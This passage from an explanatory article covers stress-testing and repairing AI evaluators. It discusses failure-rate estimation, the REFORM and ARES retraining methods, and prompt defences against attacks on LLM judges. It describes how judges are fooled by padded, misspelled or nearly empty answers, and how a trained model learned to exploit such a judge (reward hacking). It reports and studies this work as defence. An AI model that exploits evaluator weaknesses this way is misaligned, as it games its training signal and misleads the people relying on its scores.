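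2. The second lies near the predicted boundary between success and failure.
3. The third is a random input from the predicted failure region, where inputs that are common in use have a higher chance of selection.

At the end, the program runs the surrogate, which takes little compute, on a grid of 250,000 points. It adds up p(x) over the points where the surrogate predicts a failure and divides by the sum of p(x) over all points. One run therefore covers all three validation tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely one and estimating how often failures occur.

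The main test was of a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's camera. The search varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator produced the matching image. The researchers assumed that angles cluster around 3 degrees and that detections are needed more often close to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 images the search tried, or 57.2 per cent, but the estimated failure rate in use was 0.58 per cent. Random sampling of the same number of images would have found about six failures.

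Nobody knows the network's true failure rate, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the program's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true value. Another experiment on one of these problems tested the three selection rules separately, with 90 queries per run. The last column shows the error as a percentage of the true failure rate.

| Inputs chosen | Queries that found a failure | Error in the estimated rate |
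|---|---|---|
| Uncertain inputs only | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Inputs near the boundary only | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Predicted failures only | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

The rule that found the most failures gave a poor estimate of how common they were. This problem has two separate failure regions, and a search that keeps testing where it already predicts failures can easily miss one of them.

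### Why text is harder

Moss and colleagues could write down p(x) because their main test had only two inputs and they assumed a distribution for each. They stress that the estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. With ten inputs, a grid as fine as theirs would need about 10²⁷ points, and there is no obvious way to describe text with a short list of inputs.

A tester could train a language model on an evaluator's logs and use that model's probabilities as p(x). If an attacker model writes the search's inputs, its probabilities give q(x). But a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between the models multiply. If the attacker model makes each of 200 tokens 10 per cent more likely than the model trained on the logs does, the two probabilities for the text differ by a factor of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The weights would vary so much that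 one or two inputs could determine the estimate.

Working with regions is more practical. The tester defines a region with a rule or a lightweight classifier, counts how many logged inputs fall into it, and measures the evaluator's error rate on some of them. Rare regions need large logs. If a region makes up 0.1 per cent of use, 10,000 logged inputs would include only about ten from it.

Inputs written by the search are a poor substitute for the logged ones, because the search made them as misleading as it could. In the example above, optimised padding fooled the evaluator 60 per cent of the time. If ordinary padded answers fool it only 5 per cent of the time, the region contributes 0.005 percentage points to the failure rate instead of 0.06.

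### What a clean record proves

A tester with no particular region in mind can check the evaluator on a random sample of real inputs. An evaluator with failure rate r would get all of 300 such inputs right with probability (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9 per cent when r is 1 per cent. If the evaluator does get all 300 right, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

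If an evaluator makes no errors on n inputs, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean inputs, each with a reference verdict. With 300 inputs, a single failure would raise the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. If the people checking the verdicts notice only 80 per cent of the evaluator's errors, 300 apparently clean inputs give a bound of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

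A search that makes 300 queries and finds nothing gives no such bound. Suppose that a judge overrates 5 per cent of ordinary answers, that the overrated answers are all in Portuguese, and that the search only edits English answers. The search could make any number of queries without finding one of these failures. Repeating it would show only that this search rarely succeeds.

A random sample of 300 ordinary submissions will almost certainly miss an input that makes the evaluator fail but appears only once in a million submissions. An attacker who knows about that input can submit it every time. Neither method can replace the other, because the sample measures ordinary reliability and the search looks for exploitable weaknesses.

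### Retraining a reward model on its own errors

Developers can also use the failures they find to repair the evaluator. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, which uses a reward model's scores to guide a search for that model's mistakes. The search starts from a pair of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It looks for a new good answer that scores below the rejected one, or a new bad answer that scores above the preferred one.

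To write a good answer that the reward model scores low, REFORM uses a chatbot trained to follow the preferences in the data. At each step, the chatbot proposes its five most likely next tokens. REFORM scores the unfinished answer with each token added and favours the one that lowers the score most, with an adjustment to keep the text readable. To write a bad answer that scores high, it uses a chatbot trained on the same data with every preference reversed, and favours the token that raises the score most. The method needs only scores from the reward model, but a 100-token answer takes about 500 of them.

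In one example, a user asked how to carry out a cyberattack on a bank. REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals. That refusal scored −1.21, while an answer that complied with the request scored 2.08.

The program applies this search to the 5 per cent of training pairs that are easiest for the reward model. It keeps the new answers that the model scores wrongly, pairs each with the original answer it should score above or below, and trains a new reward model on the old and new data. This added about 10 per cent to the training data. No person checked the new labels, so their accuracy depends on the two chatbots writing good and bad answers as intended.

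Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the new models on preferred answers that another language model had padded, misspelled, capitalised or made repetitive. In the version published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), they report an average improvement in robustness of 35 to 45 per cent (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), although robustness to capitalisation fell slightly.

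The table shows how often the reward models preferred the right answer in ordinary, unedited pairs.

| Data and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset, original model | 63.28% |
| Anthropic's dataset, retrained with the failures | 62.69% |
| BeaverTails dataset, original model | 68.75% |
| BeaverTails dataset, retrained with the failures | 67.01% |
| BeaverTails dataset, original model trained further on the failures alone | 51.51% |

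Full retraining reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Each test used 512 pairs, so the losses amount to about three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance. The shortcut in the last row, which continued training the old model on the failures alone, left it barely better than guessing on ordinary pairs. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations too much raised ordinary accuracy only to 52.32 per cent. Anyone repairing an evaluator by training it on its failures should therefore keep ordinary examples in the training data and check ordinary accuracy afterwards.

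### Repairing the reward model and the chatbot together

A chatbot trained with a faulty reward model may have learned from the reward model's errors, and improving the reward model doesn't undo that. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) therefore repairs both the reward model and the chatbot. A language model composes harmful requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes a harmful answer and a safe one to each request. The program checks whether the reward model scores the harmful answer too highly, and an LLM judge checks whether the chatbot's own reply is harmful.

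Sometimes only the reward model or only the chatbot fails. The most serious case is when the chatbot writes a harmful reply and the reward model scores it highly, because further training would reinforce that reply. Combinations that succeed become more likely in later requests. The program collected 4,000 samples in about nine hours, with a discovery rate of 63.5 per cent.

The repair starts with the reward model, because its scores guide the chatbot's retraining. Both stages train on the failures mixed with general examples and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The next table compares ARES with the same two-stage repair run on 10,800 pairs from a general safety dataset.

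| Test of the chatbot | Before | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to HarmBench requests | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe replies to StrongREJECT requests | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 75% | 71% | 73% |

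The chatbot became much safer, but it refused slightly more harmless requests and lost 2 points on TruthfulQA. The 8-point gain in general knowledge mostly restored what the chatbot had lost in earlier training, since the original model scored 57 per cent. An LLM judge scored the replies for safety. Three annotators checked 100 of its verdicts from the search and agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96 per cent of the "unsafe" ones.

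The repaired reward model also ordered more pairs correctly on one set of harmful requests, up from 78.7 to 94.8 per cent. On harmless requests that deserve an answer, the share fell from 95.2 to 93.4 per cent. Its averages for general chat and reasoning changed by less than half a point.

When the harmless requests that sound dangerous were left out of the training data, safe replies to StrongREJECT rose from 97 to 99 per cent, but the chatbot wrongly refused 19 per cent of harmless requests instead of 10. A developer who trains an evaluator only on things it should have rejected risks replacing wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

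### Changing the prompt or filtering the input

Someone who uses a commercial judge can't retrain it, but can change its instructions or screen what it receives. Li and colleagues used RobustJudge, the program from their study of 15 attacks on LLM judges, to compare such defences. Their main metric counts an attack as successful if the judge's mark rises by more than an automatic measure of quality does, so even a small undeserved gain counts.

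On translation tasks, the attacks succeeded about 60 per cent of the time without a defence. Three defences changed the judge's prompt by marking off the answer, repeating the instructions after it or warning about manipulation, and the rate stayed between 61 and 63 per cent. A fourth, retokenisation, splits the answer's words into different tokens. It cut the average success rate to 16.67 per cent but did almost nothing against two attacks, which still succeeded 100 and 90 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that retokenisation can make a model worse at handling ordinary text.

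Two detectors that look for statistically unusual text were right about half the time on samples split evenly between attacks and honest answers, no better than guessing. A language model asked to spot attacks was right 65.67 per cent of the time. It caught about 65 per cent of the attacks but also flagged about a third of the honest answers. If 1 per cent of submitted answers were attacks, only about one in 50 of the answers it flagged would be an attack.

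The wording of the judge's prompt had a larger effect. The table shows the success rates of three attacks, averaged from the published results for each. The first three columns cover existing templates, and the last covers one that Li and colleagues produced by automatic search.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
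| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 15.4% | 9.7% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.4% | 1.1% | 42.8% | 1.1% |

No existing template was safest for every judge. Arena-Hard was among the best for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so a tester needs to check each combination of model and prompt.

The optimised template came from a simple search that divides the prompt into parts, such as the judge's role, the criteria and the output format. It changes one part at a time and keeps the version that best resists the attack. The search used only Openchat-3.5, one attack and Chinese-to-English translation. The template also worked well on the three other judges, but two existing templates did better on Openchat. The paper's text gives average attack success rates of 20.08 and 23.06 per cent for those two templates, which would reverse this comparison, but its results for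 the separate attacks average 2.08 and 3.06 per cent.

### What training does with the failures that remain

Repair rarely removes every failure, and how much the remaining ones matter depends on how people use the evaluator. If it only marks finished work, a weakness that affects 0.1 per cent of inputs may hardly matter. If its marks are used as the reward for training another model, they change how that model writes. If the model in the worked example comes to write half its answers in the weak region, the evaluator's failure rate in use rises to 30 per cent, the same as the raw figure from the search, even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

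*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which found that judges accept nearly empty answers, describes a training run that collapsed this way. The model learned to write only a short opening of the kind that normally introduces a solution, and the judge marked these openings as correct.

*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 synthesis of research on evaluators, notes that an evaluator's error affects training only if the model can produce answers that trigger it, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model actually writes. If the model writes such an answer once in a million attempts on average, a training run of a million attempts has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. If the rate is once in a billion, the chance is 0.1 per cent.

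A standard formula shows what can happen to an error within reach. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, with a weight β. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward, the ideal result of such training is a model that writes y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp( R(y)/β )

An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. With β = 0.1, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 rises by a factor of about 22,000 relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0.

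Suppose that once in 10,000 attempts, the model writes an empty answer that the judge scores 1, the same as a correct answer. The table shows the result for an easy question and a hard one.

| Question | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Empty answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 99.96% | 0.03% |
| Hard | 0.001% | 6% | 64% |

On the easy question, correct answers are so common that nearly all the gain goes to them. The trick is ten times as common as a correct answer on the hard question, both before and after training. So a small weakness in an evaluator is most dangerous when the model being trained rarely answers correctly. Real training seldom reaches this ideal result, and a trick learned on hard questions may spread to easy ones.

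A tester can use the reachability condition to decide which failures to repair first. Scrambled text that only a specially trained attacker produces is a smaller threat to an ordinary training run than a habit the model already has, such as padding. The tester can sample many answers from the model before training and look for known failures among them. This check can't rule out failures that become reachable only after training changes the model.

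### Do repairs carry over to new attacks?

Retraining may fix only the failures somebody has found. If so, a searcher can move to the next weakness, as happened when two new variants got past Philipp's first repair to the code that prints a verdict.

When Liang and colleagues repeated the ARES search after the repair, the discovery rate fell from 63.5 to 4.3 per cent. The search used the same topics, personas, goals and tactics as before, so the drop is mainly evidence that the repair worked on the kinds of failure the search can find. Adv-RM's retraining result has the same limitation, because the new attackers used the original reward.

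Other results suggest that repairs carry over to some extent. ARES improved the reward model on harmful requests from an independent benchmark. REFORM made reward models more resistant to edits written by a separate language model. The optimised judge prompt, developed against one attack, also did well against two others. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, a judge trained to reject answers cut off after their opening also resisted the nearly empty answers that had fooled other judges.

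In most of these cases, however, the new test resembled the old failures. REFORM's search had produced misspelled, capitalised and long-winded answers, like the edits in the test. One of the two other attacks on the optimised prompt combines several techniques, including the kind used to develop the prompt. ARES is not designed to stop attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a request, and Liang and colleagues say it may miss failures in long conversations.

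The objection is therefore too strong if it means that retraining only memorises individual inputs, but it is right about unfamiliar kinds of failure. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim universal robustness, and they say their search may not be able to generate every possible failure. Neither they nor Liang and colleagues attacked their repaired models with a different search method. A developer could do this by repairing an evaluator with failures from one search, such as REFORM's, and then running another, such as an evolutionary search or a trained attacker, on the old and new versions with the same query budget. If the second search finds failures just as quickly in both, the repair has not helped against that kind of attack.
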